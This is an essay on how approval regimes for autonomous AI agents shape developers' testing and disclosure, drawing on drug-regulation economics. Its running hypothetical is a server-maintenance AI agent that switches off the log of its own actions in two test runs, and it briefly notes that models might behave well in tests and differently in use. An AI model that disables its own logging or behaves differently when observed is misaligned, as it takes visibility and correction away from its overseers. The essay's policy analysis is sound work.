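# Staged and conditional approval versus yes-or-no approval for deploying autonomous AI

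## What approval regimes do and what regulators cannot see

Governments keep some risky products, such as medicines, off the market until an official body has examined evidence about them and given permission. The regulator can give full approval or grant limited permission that widens, lapses or ends as evidence comes in. Since 2023, many people have proposed a similar system for AI. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, list Microsoft and the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, among those who want licensing in the style of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Most of these proposals concern frontier models, general-purpose models at or near the highest current level of capability. The regulator would get most of its evidence from the developer, so its decisions would depend heavily on what the developer chooses to share.

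Suppose a company is about to release an AI agent that maintains customers' servers. An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks and takes actions with little or no human approval of each step. In two of the last fifty test runs, the agent switched off the log of its own actions and kept working. Nobody at the company knows why. It could be a quirk of the test setup, or customers could encounter the same behavior within a week of release. The company now holds an adverse finding, which is evidence that its product is riskier than the regulator believes. Honest disclosure would mean giving the regulator all of that evidence, accurately and in time to affect its decision. Disclosure might also delay the release by months and let a rival release first.

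### Approval regulation and its neighbours

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator makes a firm run tests before it takes some further step, such as releasing a product, and then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take it. They argue that the required testing and the veto strengthen each other. A regulator that can refuse has the leverage to say how firms must test, and a reason to check that they did. A firm that faces a stricter standard than it would set for itself runs more tests than it otherwise would. Because drug companies earn more from new products than from old ones, even a profitable company wants to stay in good standing with the regulator that will judge its next application. That incentive presumably works only on conduct the regulator can observe.

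Several other regulatory instruments do part of what approval does. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. Of these, licensing is the closest to approval.

Registration requires a developer to tell the government about a product, but not to show that it is safe enough. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes a version in which developers would tell a confidential national registry how large their model is, what data went into it, what tests they have run and what they know about the risks. They would not have to run particular tests or meet any standard. The server company would have to report the two bad runs, with penalties for omissions, but could still release the agent. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model's registration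 is valid, so the government could halt deployment quickly by suspending the registration.

Standards describe good practice, but a firm that falls short of one can still sell its product unless a law makes permission depend on meeting it. In an audit, someone examines the firm or its product, but the result doesn't bind anyone by itself. Liability applies after the harm, when a court makes the firm pay, so it affects earlier decisions only to the extent that the firm expects to pay. All three can be used alongside approval, as they are in medicine.

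### Four forms of permission

The forms differ mainly in how often the regulator decides and in how much it knows at the time.

| Form | What the regulator decides | When | On what evidence | How the regulator reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no approval | Whether the product may go on sale at all | Once, before release | Tests the developer has finished | By a separate order against a product already in use |
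| Conditional approval | Whether to allow sale now, and what the developer still owes | Before release, with a later check | Incomplete results, then a confirmatory study to show that the expected benefit is real | By ending the permission if the developer breaks the conditions or the study fails |
| Staged approval | How much wider use or autonomy to allow next | Before each widening | Results from the previous stage | By holding the developer at a stage, moving it back or suspending it |
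| Release followed by surveillance | Whether a product already on sale may stay there | After release | Inspections, incident reports and other data from use | By ordering withdrawal |

Real regimes combine staged and yes-or-no approval. The FDA makes a yes-or-no decision on a new drug, but only after staged trials that test first for basic toxicity, usually in people without the disease, and then for safety and efficacy in patients. After approval, the agency can demand more studies, change the label or take the drug off the market. The power to withdraw a drug makes approval reversible "at least in fact", as Carpenter and Ezell put it.

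US drug regulation began mainly with checks on medicines already on sale. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let the federal government inspect medicines on the market and remove them, but gave it no power to block most new ones beforehand (vaccines had been subject to something like pre-sale approval since 1902). Review before sale came in the 1930s, and manufacturers have had to prove effectiveness since 1962.

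For the server company, the approval regime determines when anyone will ask about the log. Under yes-or-no approval, a finding that arrives after the single decision date cannot affect the decision. Under surveillance alone, nobody has to ask until customers are already running the agent.

### Two errors

A regulator can err by approving a harmful product or by refusing a good one. In *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007), Carpenter and Ting use the statistical terms Type I and Type II for these errors, and count delay as a form of Type II error.

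Carpenter and Ting's example of a harmful approval is Vioxx, an arthritis drug that Merck withdrew in September 2004 after a trial showed double the rate of heart attacks and strokes found in the control group. In a controversial memorandum, the FDA epidemiologist David Graham attributed 27,000 to 55,000 deaths between 1999 and 2003 to people taking Vioxx instead of similar drugs. Their example of a harmful delay is beta-blockers, heart drugs that reached American patients late. The physician William Wardell estimated that one such delay caused more than 10,000 deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting call that figure plausible but note that Wardell used no rigorous statistical method and that they knew of no replication.

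Mistaken approvals are easier to see than mistaken refusals. People who take a harmful drug can, in principle, be counted, but the people an unavailable drug would have saved can only be estimated. The same would be true of an AI agent. If the server agent deletes a hospital's records, people will hear about it. If the regulator refuses the agent and thousands of servers go unpatched, the resulting break-ins will look like ordinary crime.

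Given the same evidence, a stricter regulator makes fewer harmful approvals but more mistaken refusals. Better evidence can reduce both errors, which is the main reason to care about honest disclosure, but it has to be evidence about the right thing. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) analyzes mathematically when a regulator can keep out non-compliant AI providers without also excluding compliant ones. It warns that a poorly chosen measure can lend "false legitimacy to weak compliance standards".

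### Why the developer knows more

Carpenter and Ting's model shows how even a small information advantage for the firm causes difficulty. Neither the firm nor the regulator knows a product's quality, x, for certain, but the firm starts with a better estimate, as though it had already seen how many of n trials succeeded. It can then run further trials in public, apply for approval or give up. The firm gains x from approval and the regulator gains x minus k, so the regulator wants an expected quality of at least k, and the firm would accept less.

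In an illustrative case that satisfies the model's conditions, n is 10 and the quality standard k is 0.32. A strong firm has privately seen 3 successes in 10, and a weak firm has seen 2. Each then runs two public trials and gets one success and one failure. The strong firm's product now has an expected quality of 4/12, or about 0.33, which meets the standard, while the weak firm's has 3/12, or 0.25, which does not. The public record is the same for both, so the regulator has to guess which firm it is facing from the firm's willingness to pay for trials and to apply. Carpenter and Ting find that the regulator can deter the worst products this way but cannot screen out those just below the standard.

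The model generously assumes that every trial is public, so the firm can keep only its starting estimate private. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that this assumption sometimes fails even for drugs, where a company may have access to parts of its late-stage trial records that the regulator lacks. It fails much more badly for AI, because the server company could run its fifty tests on its own machines without any outsider knowing.

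Hadfield contrasts AI models with cars and medical devices, which researchers can buy, take apart and test using publicly available science. Outside researchers cannot reproduce the largest AI models, and the staff who might be able to answer some questions about risk are bound by confidentiality to their employers. Carpenter and Ezell describe several ways a regulator could end up making decisions with incomplete information. It might not know that a laboratory exists, or it might know the laboratory but see only some of its tests. It might examine a model but never see a version that someone later modified. It might also see every test and still miss dangerous behaviour that none of them detected.

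A developer can also use a system before releasing it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that companies use AI internally to write code and speed up research, often with fewer safeguards than customers get. This use produces no customer complaints, press coverage or independent analysis. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, work on site with live monitoring data, and drug companies must send trial protocols to the FDA before testing starts. A regulator whose authority begins at release would miss this earlier period, when the company may be learning the most about what its system does.

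Giving an outside evaluator access helps to a limited extent. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined how far AI was speeding up research at the developer Anthropic. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it aimed to avoid helping other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made these redactions. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret it. A developer can therefore hold evidence that a regulator lacks and still not know what it shows, so a regulator that receives only the developer's conclusions may be relying on a guess.

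### Three ways disclosure fails

The simplest way for a company to have nothing to report is not to test. If the server company had never left its agent running long enough to interfere with the log, it could have truthfully reported no adverse findings. Required testing is meant to prevent this, but firms do not always carry it out. Even in medicine, Carpenter and Ezell note, companies never begin or never complete many of the studies due after approval. Regulators also have to think of the right test. Before the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors ran stress tests that did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

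A developer may also **test but withhold** the results, so that the evidence exists but the regulator does not see it. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) reviews research on food labels for its bearing on AI markets. This research shows that when disclosure is voluntary, makers of good products tend to disclose and makers of bad ones often do not. A regulator can treat silence as a bad sign only if it knows that a test took place. Legal exposure gives developers a further reason to withhold results. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) worried that, without some protection, a developer that discovers a risk before it has a fix may have strong reasons to keep quiet.

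A company can also **report late or misleadingly**. The server company could disclose the two runs a month after release, or disclose them on time as "log retained in 96% of runs" on page 212 of the filing. The figure is correct, but a hurried official would learn nothing from it. California suspended the robotaxi company Cruise's driverless permits in 2023 partly because of a similar dispute over how fully the company had described a crash.

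None of this covers a developer that reports everything faithfully but is wrong. Test questions can leak into a model's training data and inflate its scores, and some researchers worry that training may teach advanced models to behave well in tests but differently in use. If a regulator punished these measurement failures as concealment, developers would have one more reason not to look for them.

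### What "increasingly autonomous" means

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as how far an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and sorts agents into five levels by the role left to the user. Capability, by contrast, is how well the agent performs on tests. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such definitions, also cautions that capability tests alone cannot establish how autonomous an agent is. For example, the server agent might be able to rebuild a whole network but still have to ask for permission before every command.

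The best-known current measure, the 50% time horizon, measures capability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. A ten-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can safely run unattended for ten hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models were rapidly getting better at work relevant to AI research and development, and that their abilities were getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original plot showed the horizon doubling every four months. The November update added much longer tasks and found some capabilities still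 improving exponentially.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a re-analysis by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation, but that a systematic error in the human timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) calculated that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. AI also lags on work that calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, Newsroom America reported.

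Longer horizons matter to a regulator because they give customers more reason to stop supervising an agent. A customer gains little by letting an agent run alone if it fails after ten minutes, but a great deal if it can usually finish a day's work. The developer and the customer decide how much freedom the agent gets, and a licence could limit that freedom separately from the model's capability. The server agent could start by proposing commands for a person to approve, and run them itself only after the company had explained what happened to the log.

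## How a single yes-or-no decision shapes testing and disclosure

Suppose the law lets the regulator decide only whether the company may sell the server agent. The company knows this before it starts testing, so the rule affects how many tests it runs, whether it applies for approval and what it puts in the file. Economists have studied these choices mostly for drugs. In their models, a regulator can keep out products whose makers know they are bad, but is much less able to keep out those whose makers only suspect it. Most of these models assume that trial results are public. Older research on what sellers tell buyers covers evidence that a firm can withhold.

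### Test, apply or give up

In Carpenter and Ting's model, the firm has up to three turns. On each of the first two, it can run a trial, submit an application or withdraw. On the last, it can only submit or withdraw. Trials and filing both cost money. Once the firm applies, the regulator approves or rejects the product and the game ends. Carpenter and Ting note that they left out the regulator's ability to audit the firm, ask for another trial or monitor the product after sale.

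In the earlier example, the strong firm has a private record of 3 successes in 10 and the weak firm has 2 in 10. The regulator requires an expected quality of at least 0.32, so neither firm qualifies at the start. The strong firm qualifies after one successful trial, which raises its expected quality to 4/11, or about 0.36. The same result raises the weak firm to only 3/11, or about 0.27, so it needs a second success. If the first trial fails, the strong firm can still qualify by passing the second (4/12, or about 0.33), but the weak firm would reach only 3/12, or 0.25. After two failures, both firms withdraw.

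Applications backed by a single successful trial are the hard ones for the regulator. If it approved them all, weak firms would apply too, and where most firms are weak, the average application would fall short of the standard. If it rejected them all, it would turn away the strong firms. In equilibrium, it approves them at random, at a rate that makes a weak firm indifferent between applying now and running another trial. Real agencies don't decide at random, but a firm that can't predict its reviewers' judgment faces similar uncertainty.

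The approval rate depends on how much a trial costs the firm. Carpenter and Ting's formulas give the rates below for an illustrative case in which three in ten firms are strong, filing costs 0.2 (in the same units as quality), and successful firms apply early.

| Cost of one trial | Approval rate after one success | Approval rate after a failure, then a success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (typically a large firm) | 86.3% | 82.2% |
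| 0.003 (typically a small firm) | 85.6% | 86.6% |

After one success, a weak firm can apply at once or pay for a second trial that might make its product acceptable. If trials are cheap, the firm is more willing to wait, so the regulator needs to reject fewer early applications to discourage bluffing. After a failure, the regulator approves more readily when trials are expensive, because a firm that pays for another trial after a bad result must be fairly confident. Within each column, the mix of strong and weak applicants is the same for both firms, so a higher approval rate also produces more harmful approvals.

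Large firms usually pay less per trial because they have done similar work before. Therefore, when testing is short, harmful approvals are more likely for large firms, and mistaken refusals are more likely for small ones. The pattern reverses when testing is long. The differences in the example are modest, at less than one percentage point after short testing and about four points after long testing.

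Carpenter and Ting tested the predictions about harmful approvals on FDA data. Among 196 drugs approved between 1976 and 1985, they treated major label changes as signs of error. Among 1,071 later approvals, they looked for drugs that left the market in another rich country or never entered several such markets. For larger firms with long development times, more experience was associated with fewer apparent errors in both datasets. The evidence for short development times was mixed. In the labelling data, the expected pattern was statistically significant only in a group of 18 drugs.

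The model also implies that expensive applications lead to more harmful approvals, because they make firms look confident and the regulator then approves more readily. A 1992 law charged drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and reviews got faster. Faster reviews were associated with fewer apparent errors, though the association was statistically significant on only one of two measures. Carpenter and Ting acknowledge that something else could have changed in the same years, such as the technology for detecting hazards before approval.

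### When a bad product is worth submitting

In Carpenter and Ting's model, nobody knows a product's quality for certain. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, started from a simpler case in which the firm knows that its product doesn't work. Suppose a trial costs C, approval is worth R, and a useless product passes by luck with probability a, the false-approval rate. On average, applying earns the firm a × R − C. The firm will apply if this is positive, so the regulator can deter it by keeping a below C/R.

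A firm can profit from testing a product it knows is useless. If the trial costs $20 million, approval is worth $1 billion and the false-approval rate is 5%, the trial brings in $50 million on average, for an expected gain of $30 million. To make the trial unprofitable, the regulator has to get the false-approval rate below 2%, which is the cost of the trial divided by the reward. Repeated attempts don't help the firm once the rate is that low because, as Tetenov points out in *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives* (2017), it pays for the trial every time.

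The same test can therefore work well for one product and badly for another. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) considers a $10 million trial that effective drugs pass 80% of the time and ineffective ones 5% of the time. If approval earns $100 million, makers of ineffective drugs would lose money on average, so they don't apply and every approved drug works. If approval earns $1 billion, they all apply. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs would then be ineffective.

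Tetenov estimated that the average late-stage drug trial cost $119.2 million and that approval brought about $802 million in profit, which puts the break-even rate at 14.9%. The profit figure is actually average research spending per approved drug, which an earlier study had found to be about equal to profit. For a drug in the top tenth by sales, the break-even rate falls to 2.7%, so a single test at the conventional 5% level would not deter a firm from testing a drug it knew was useless. The FDA usually requires two successful trials, which is far stricter. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (Shi, Bates and Wainwright, 2024) analyzes a simplified version of this requirement, under which a useless drug is approved about once in 1,600 attempts.

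A regulator can also be too strict. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) extends the analysis by letting firms choose how many patients to enrol. In its model, no maker of an ineffective product applies once the permitted false-approval rate falls below a critical threshold. Tightening the standard further prevents no more harmful approvals, but it drives away effective products that would earn little. Using rough public figures for drug costs and revenues, the paper finds that the common 5% limit is about right for a drug with median revenue. For a cancer drug earning around $5 billion, the critical threshold is between 10% and 20%. On those figures, a 5% limit discourages some useful drugs without preventing any more harmful approvals.

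The regulator would struggle to notice this loss, because it sees the good products that fail but not the ones that firms never submit. Hossain and colleagues give an example in which a looser standard raises the failure rate among good products, because firms start to submit ones that are only slightly better than existing products. An official looking at that rate might conclude that the change had backfired, even though fewer good products were being lost overall. Tetenov had made the related point in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (2014) that once a deterrent is in place, the regulator cannot observe the firms that stay away.

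#### Firms that only have doubts

Few companies know that their product is bad. The server company, for instance, has two worrying runs and no explanation. Shi and colleagues worked out how pessimistic a firm can be and still apply. If the reward is still $1 billion and the trial still costs $20 million, but the false-approval rate falls to 1% and an effective product has an 80% chance of passing, their formula implies that a firm will apply even if it thinks there is a 98.7% chance that its product is ineffective. To that firm, the chance that the product works is worth about $10 million, and the chance of a mistaken approval is worth about another $10 million. If every applicant were this doubtful, about half of all approvals would be mistakes.

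Companies that dislike risk would hold back more. Shi and colleagues calculated upper limits on the share of false approvals, assuming a $200 million trial and an effective drug worth $50 billion. Under the two-trial standard, the limit was 13.5% for companies that care only about average profit and 5.1% for highly cautious ones. With a single, stricter trial, the limits were 56% and about 31%. The real shares could be much lower.

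It is less clear whether the firm's own doubt calls for a stricter test. Under some further assumptions, Tetenov finds that the break-even rate still keeps out every firm whose product would do more harm than good on average. Shi and colleagues usually find that a stricter test is needed. The results differ because Tetenov weighs each mistake by the size of the harm, while Shi and colleagues treat all false approvals as equally bad. Tetenov's approach seems reasonable for a drug that is slightly worse than its rivals. It is harder to apply to an AI agent whose worst failures are rare and very large, since a regulator would have to know how large those failures would be.

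#### Cheap tests

The break-even rule relies on testing being expensive. If the required evaluation cost the server company $20,000, with the same $1 billion at stake, the false-approval rate would have to be below one in 50,000. Cheap tests are also easy to repeat. An agent with a 5% chance of passing has a 64% chance of passing at least once in twenty independent attempts.

Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus reach a compatible conclusion about studies that test several claims at once in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*. The regulator doesn't need a stricter standard for each claim if research costs rise in proportion to the number of claims, but does if extra claims cost nothing to test. Software evaluation is presumably closer to the second case, because much of the work goes into building the test and little into running it again.

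A large application fee would restore some of the deterrent, but it would also keep out small firms with good products. The regulator could instead replace the all-or-nothing reward with one that grows with the evidence, as in the contracts studied by Bates and colleagues and in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026).

### What silence tells the regulator

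The server company ran its fifty tests in private, so the regulator would learn about the two bad runs only if the company chose to report them. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom gave a reason to expect the company to report them even if no law required it, an argument now known as unravelling.

Suppose every company has a safety score between 0 and 100, with all scores equally likely. A company can prove its score or stay silent, but it can't lie. If nobody discloses, the regulator assumes each company scores 50, the average. Companies above 50 then gain by proving their scores. Once they do, the silent companies average 25, so those above 25 have a reason to disclose too. This continues until only a company scoring 0 has nothing to gain from disclosing, so the regulator can assume that any silent company scores 0.

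The argument depends on a company benefiting from every improvement in the regulator's opinion of it. Under yes-or-no approval, a company benefits only if that opinion rises enough to get it approved. If the pass mark is 40 and silent companies average 50, the regulator could approve them all, and none would gain by proving its score. Two fifths of the approved products would then fall below the standard. The regulator can avoid this by refusing any company that does not prove a score of at least 40, which is roughly what approval regimes do with required tests. But a company that has proved it passes still has no reason to disclose anything more.

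A firm has the most reason to hide a failed trial when its results barely meet the standard for approval. Carpenter and Ting's strong firm, with 4 successes in 12 trials, just meets the standard of 0.32. If it privately ran one more trial that failed, its expected quality would fall to 4/13, or 0.31, and it would lose the approval. Hiding that one result is therefore worth as much to the firm as the approval. A firm with 6 successes in 12 would still pass comfortably after another failure, so it has little reason to hide one.

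Unravelling also requires the regulator to know that the company has evidence. Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, showed in 1985 that when the regulator doesn't know this, companies with bad results can stay silent and pass for companies with no results. Imagine 120 companies, of which 90 have tested their products and 30 have not. The tested companies that score above 33 disclose. The 30 or so that score lower stay silent, as do the 30 untested ones. The silent companies that tested average about 17 and the untested ones would average 50, so the regulator's best guess for a silent company's score is 33. Given that guess, no company gains by changing its decision.

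The server company could withhold information in the same way. If it doesn't mention the activity log in its application, the regulator can't tell whether the log stayed on or the company never checked. Requiring firms to register trials in advance reduces this ambiguity, because the regulator can ask about a registered trial that has no result. Registration works less well when a company can run a test in an afternoon without telling anyone.

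### Choosing not to know

A duty to report whatever the company finds, the obvious remedy, can give it a reason to look for less. Suppose the server company is considering a month-long test that costs $1 million and has a 10% chance of finding a serious fault. Fixing the fault before release would save the company $30 million in later damage, so the test is worth $3 million on average. Without a duty to disclose, the company runs the test. Now suppose it must report any fault, and that reporting one delays approval at a cost of $50 million. This adds an expected $5 million to the test's $1 million cost, so the company is better off not running it.

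Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1985 that a duty to disclose test results can discourage testing even when the test is free. Without the duty, buyers suspect that a silent seller has tested its product and disliked the result, so the seller tests and publishes to remove that suspicion. If everyone obeys a duty to disclose, buyers can conclude that a silent seller did not test. The seller can then credibly claim not to know the test result, which is often profitable.

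In Steven Shavell's 1994 analysis, the cost of testing varies between firms in ways that outsiders can't see. As in Dye's account, outsiders therefore can't tell whether a silent firm has no results or is withholding bad ones. A firm has more reason to test if it is allowed to withhold bad results. But some of the extra testing could be socially wasteful, and a duty to disclose could reduce that waste, so Shavell did not conclude that the law should leave disclosure up to sellers.

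Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell returned to the problem in 2012, looking at product risks. Consumers do better if a firm has to share the information it already has. But firms gather more information when disclosure is voluntary, and this can make the voluntary rule better overall. They found that the choice of rule makes no difference under strict liability, because a firm that has to pay for all the harm its product causes, whether or not it was careless, can't profit from consumers' ignorance of a risk.

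An AI developer's liability could well be less than the harm its system causes, if only because the harm could exceed the company's assets. Polinsky and Shavell's trade-off would then remain, even with fines for concealment, because those fines apply only to a company that has found something to conceal.

A regulator with a veto can act more directly by refusing any application that lacks the test. The company then can't gain by staying ignorant of what the test measures. But it can still avoid tests the regulator didn't think to require, and once it has passed the required ones, it has good financial reasons not to look further.

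### What the gate gets right

Yes-or-no approval still produces a great deal of evidence that firms would otherwise have little reason to pay for. In Carpenter and Ting's model, a firm that could sell without permission would skip the trials, because they cost money and any sale brings in revenue. When the regulator has a veto, neither the strong firm nor the weak one can sell until it has produced at least one success in public. The regulator can then "skim", as they put it, the best products from a group it would have rejected as a whole.

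Firms do much of the sorting of new drugs before the FDA decides anything. Of 16,723 drugs that had reached human trials and for which Carpenter and Ting had reliable records, firms had submitted only 2,789 to the FDA, or about one in six. They had abandoned the others or left their status unresolved. The approval requirement doesn't explain all of this, since firms would have dropped some of the drugs for commercial reasons. But a company deciding whether to fund the next trial knows that the results will have to satisfy the FDA, and it can stop before it spends more.

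A regulator that wants a difficult test done will also usually find it easier to insist before approval, while it can still say no. At that point the company has spent money on the product and earned nothing from it, so it has strong reasons to answer questions quickly. After release, the company has revenue, and customers who would object to losing the product.

Repeated dealings with a regulator may also encourage honesty. Tetenov's break-even rule describes a single encounter, with no reputation at stake. Suppose that hiding an adverse finding would earn a company $100 million, but that discovery would lead the regulator to slow down its later applications, costing it $400 million. The company then has a financial reason to disclose if it thinks the chance of discovery is greater than one in four. This incentive applies to a developer that expects to release new models for years, but not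 to a start-up with one product. It may also have little effect on a developer that believes its next release will decide who dominates the market.

This works only if the regulator holds past concealment against a firm, and research on repeat applicants doesn't establish that. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) models a regulator that treats approval as hard to reverse and learns about a firm from its applications. In the model, firms that apply often can expect faster and more likely approval, even if their reputation for safety is below average, because the regulator is less uncertain about them and learns less by waiting. Carpenter also cites a study by Mary Olson, who found that firms with more applications got faster FDA reviews and suggested that the agency took experience as a sign of quality. On either explanation, a firm could get easier treatment by applying often,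 whether or not it had been candid about its earlier products.

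## How permission that grows or can be withdrawn changes the incentives

A regulator that decides only once gives up most of its leverage when it approves. Suppose it could instead let the server company sell its agent to twenty customers for six months, look at the results, and then widen, keep or withdraw the permission. The company would still need the regulator's consent after the agent had started earning money, but it would also start earning before anyone was sure the agent was safe. Whether this makes the company more honest depends on whether it does better by reporting a bad result than by hiding it or never looking for it.

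### Testing before release, learning after it

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models a product that is either good or bad for society, though nobody knows which. Before release, the firm can pay for tests. After release, use of the product provides evidence at no extra charge, but if the product is bad, the public suffers while the evidence builds up. Everyone sees the same evidence and so agrees on the probability that the product is good.

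A planner in charge of every decision would set three thresholds for that probability. To use invented numbers, the planner might abandon the product before release if the probability fell to 20%, release it at 80%, and withdraw it after release if the probability fell back to 45%. At 60%, the planner would keep testing an unreleased product but leave a released one on sale. This is because testing before release provides more evidence without exposing anyone, whereas after release the only evidence comes from use, and withdrawal is final. A regulator may therefore be acting sensibly when it tolerates a product it would not approve today.

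In the model, the firm earns the same income whether the product is good or bad, so without regulation it would release the product at once and never withdraw it. The firm may also receive only part of the benefit of a good product. A vaccine, for example, protects people who never paid for it. Henry and colleagues compare three ways of bringing the firm's choices closer to the planner's.

Under liability, the firm pays for as long as a bad product stays on sale. If the firm captured the whole benefit of a good product, making it pay for the whole harm of a bad one would lead it to make the same choices as the planner. If it captures only part of the benefit, full liability makes it abandon testing too soon and withdraw products too readily, so the best charge is lower than the harm.

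When a regulator can withdraw a product, the firm decides when to release it and the regulator decides when it must leave the market. The firm sticks with a doubtful product longer than it would under liability, because it pays no damages if the product turns out bad. It also has a reason to test before release, because a product that only just meets the standard for staying on sale could be withdrawn almost immediately. Favorable results before release help keep the product on sale longer.

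Under authorisation, the regulator controls both release and withdrawal, but the firm decides when to give up testing. The regulator can influence that choice only by making success easier or harder. If a good product would bring large benefits that the firm can't charge for, the firm gives up too soon. Henry and colleagues find that the regulator should then drop liability altogether and set both the approval and withdrawal thresholds below the planner's ideal. These lower thresholds could still be demanding. If the outside benefits are small, the regulator should keep the planner's thresholds and use liability to discourage firms from spending too long on doubtful products.

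The argument for leniency depends on the regulator being unable to subsidise tests freely. If it could, it would not need to lower its standards to encourage them. The model also assumes that the regulator pursues the public interest and that customers don't react to bad news on their own.

The most important assumption about disclosure in Henry and colleagues' model is that all evidence is public. They defend this for drugs because companies must report trial results and later side effects, but they also cite Vioxx, where evidence of harm found after approval went unreported. The model can tolerate a low approval threshold because later evidence of harm will push a harmful product off the market. If the firm can withhold that evidence, the product stays on sale and the low threshold loses its safeguard.

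Henry and colleagues find support for their prediction in aviation, where the US regulator lets manufacturers certify much of their own work. A 2015 audit found that one manufacturer had approved 90% of the design decisions for its own aircraft. Boeing's 737 MAX received certification 394 days after its first flight, and the US government grounded it after two fatal crashes. The case supports the claim that regulators are often lenient, but it also suggests that leniency is risky.

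### Promising not to reopen a decision

Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023) show in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* that a regulator's power to change its mind can stop useful products from appearing at all.

In one model, the regulator first decides whether a firm may go ahead. Once the activity starts, everyone learns how good or bad it is for society. The regulator can then order the firm to undo it, and does so if the harm still to come exceeds the firm's cost of undoing it. The basic argument for staged approval is that when reversal costs little, it can make sense to allow something that looks slightly harmful on average, because the regulator can keep it if it turns out well and stop it if it doesn't. This argument gets stronger as the uncertainty grows.

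The firm, however, has to consider what reversal would cost it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a product would earn its maker 1 a year for four years and is equally likely to benefit society by 8 a year or harm it by 4 a year. The regulator will learn which after the first year, and removing the product would cost the maker 6. If the regulator can then reverse its approval, the maker expects to earn 1 in the first year and 1.5 in later years, and to lose 3 from possible removal. That comes to −0.5, so it never launches. If the regulator promises not to reopen the decision, the maker launches and society can expect a benefit of 8 over the four years. Paying the maker slightly more than 0.5 to accept review would raise the expected benefit to 11, after subtracting the expected removal cost, because the regulator could remove a bad product.

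A regulator's promise not to withdraw approval is useful only when the firm expects to gain less from deployment than society does. A developer that expects large revenues from an AI agent would probably launch it despite the risk of withdrawal, so the regulator would have little reason to give up the power to withdraw approval.

Ottaviani and Wickelgren also consider what happens if only the firm learns the effects. The regulator may still be able to infer them from the firm's conduct. Suppose two companies say that merging will make them more efficient. If this is true, they can afford to keep prices low until the review, but if it is false, low prices may cost them more than the merger is worth. The regulator can then let the merger stand only if prices stay low enough. In the best outcome, the regulator makes the same decisions it would have made knowing the truth.

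This works only if the firm's profits rise with the benefit to society. If an AI agent were both most profitable and most dangerous when least supervised, the maker of the most dangerous agent would have the strongest reason to behave well until the review was over.

A firm can also make approval harder to reverse. Ottaviani and Wickelgren point to Facebook, which began integrating WhatsApp with its own platform after buying it, making a break-up costlier. The server company could likewise build its agent so deeply into customers' systems that removing it would cause outages. A regulator deciding at that point would have to tolerate more harm than it would have accepted at the start. Limiting the number of customers in the first stage would reduce this problem.

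The first stage also has to resemble the next one closely enough for the regulator to learn from it. Ottaviani and Wickelgren note that conditional approval is much like refusal if the conditions prevent learning. A trial in which twenty customers approve every command would provide little evidence about how the agent behaves when it runs alone.

Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp also shows that a power to reopen decisions may do little to punish companies for supplying bad information. The European Commission approved the deal in 2014 partly because it believed that matching the two services' users would be too difficult. This was wrong, and the Commission fined Facebook for supplying inaccurate information. But it let the approval stand, saying it had also considered the possibility that users could be matched.

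### How efficient oversight can discourage investigation

In Henry and colleagues' model, firms test because good evidence helps them reach the market or stay there. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus show in *Regulation and responsible innovation* (2026) how that motive can disappear when a regulator acts efficiently after release.

In the paper's model, a firm divides fixed resources between developing its product and investigating possible harm. Spending more on investigation makes the firm more likely to learn how harmful the product is, but less likely to have a product to sell. One of the paper's real examples is an OpenAI team that worked on long-term risks. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the company's computing resources, but disbanded it before it received them.

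The regulator can act only after release, when it can investigate the product, ban it, or allow it and fine the firm once there is proof of harm. Some laws may also let it ban a product without proof. The regulator cares about consumers and ignores the firm's profits, so lawmakers have to choose its powers and budget carefully if they want efficient decisions. Figueroa and colleagues prove that whenever lawmakers achieve this, the firm stops investigating.

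Suppose a product is worth 1 to consumers and 1 to its maker. It should be on sale if the harm it causes is less than 2.

Suppose first that the expected harm is 1.5. If nobody finds out the true harm, the efficient decision is to leave the product on sale, and the firm keeps its profit of 1. An investigation by the firm could lead to a fine or a ban but could not make the firm better off, so the firm prefers not to find out.

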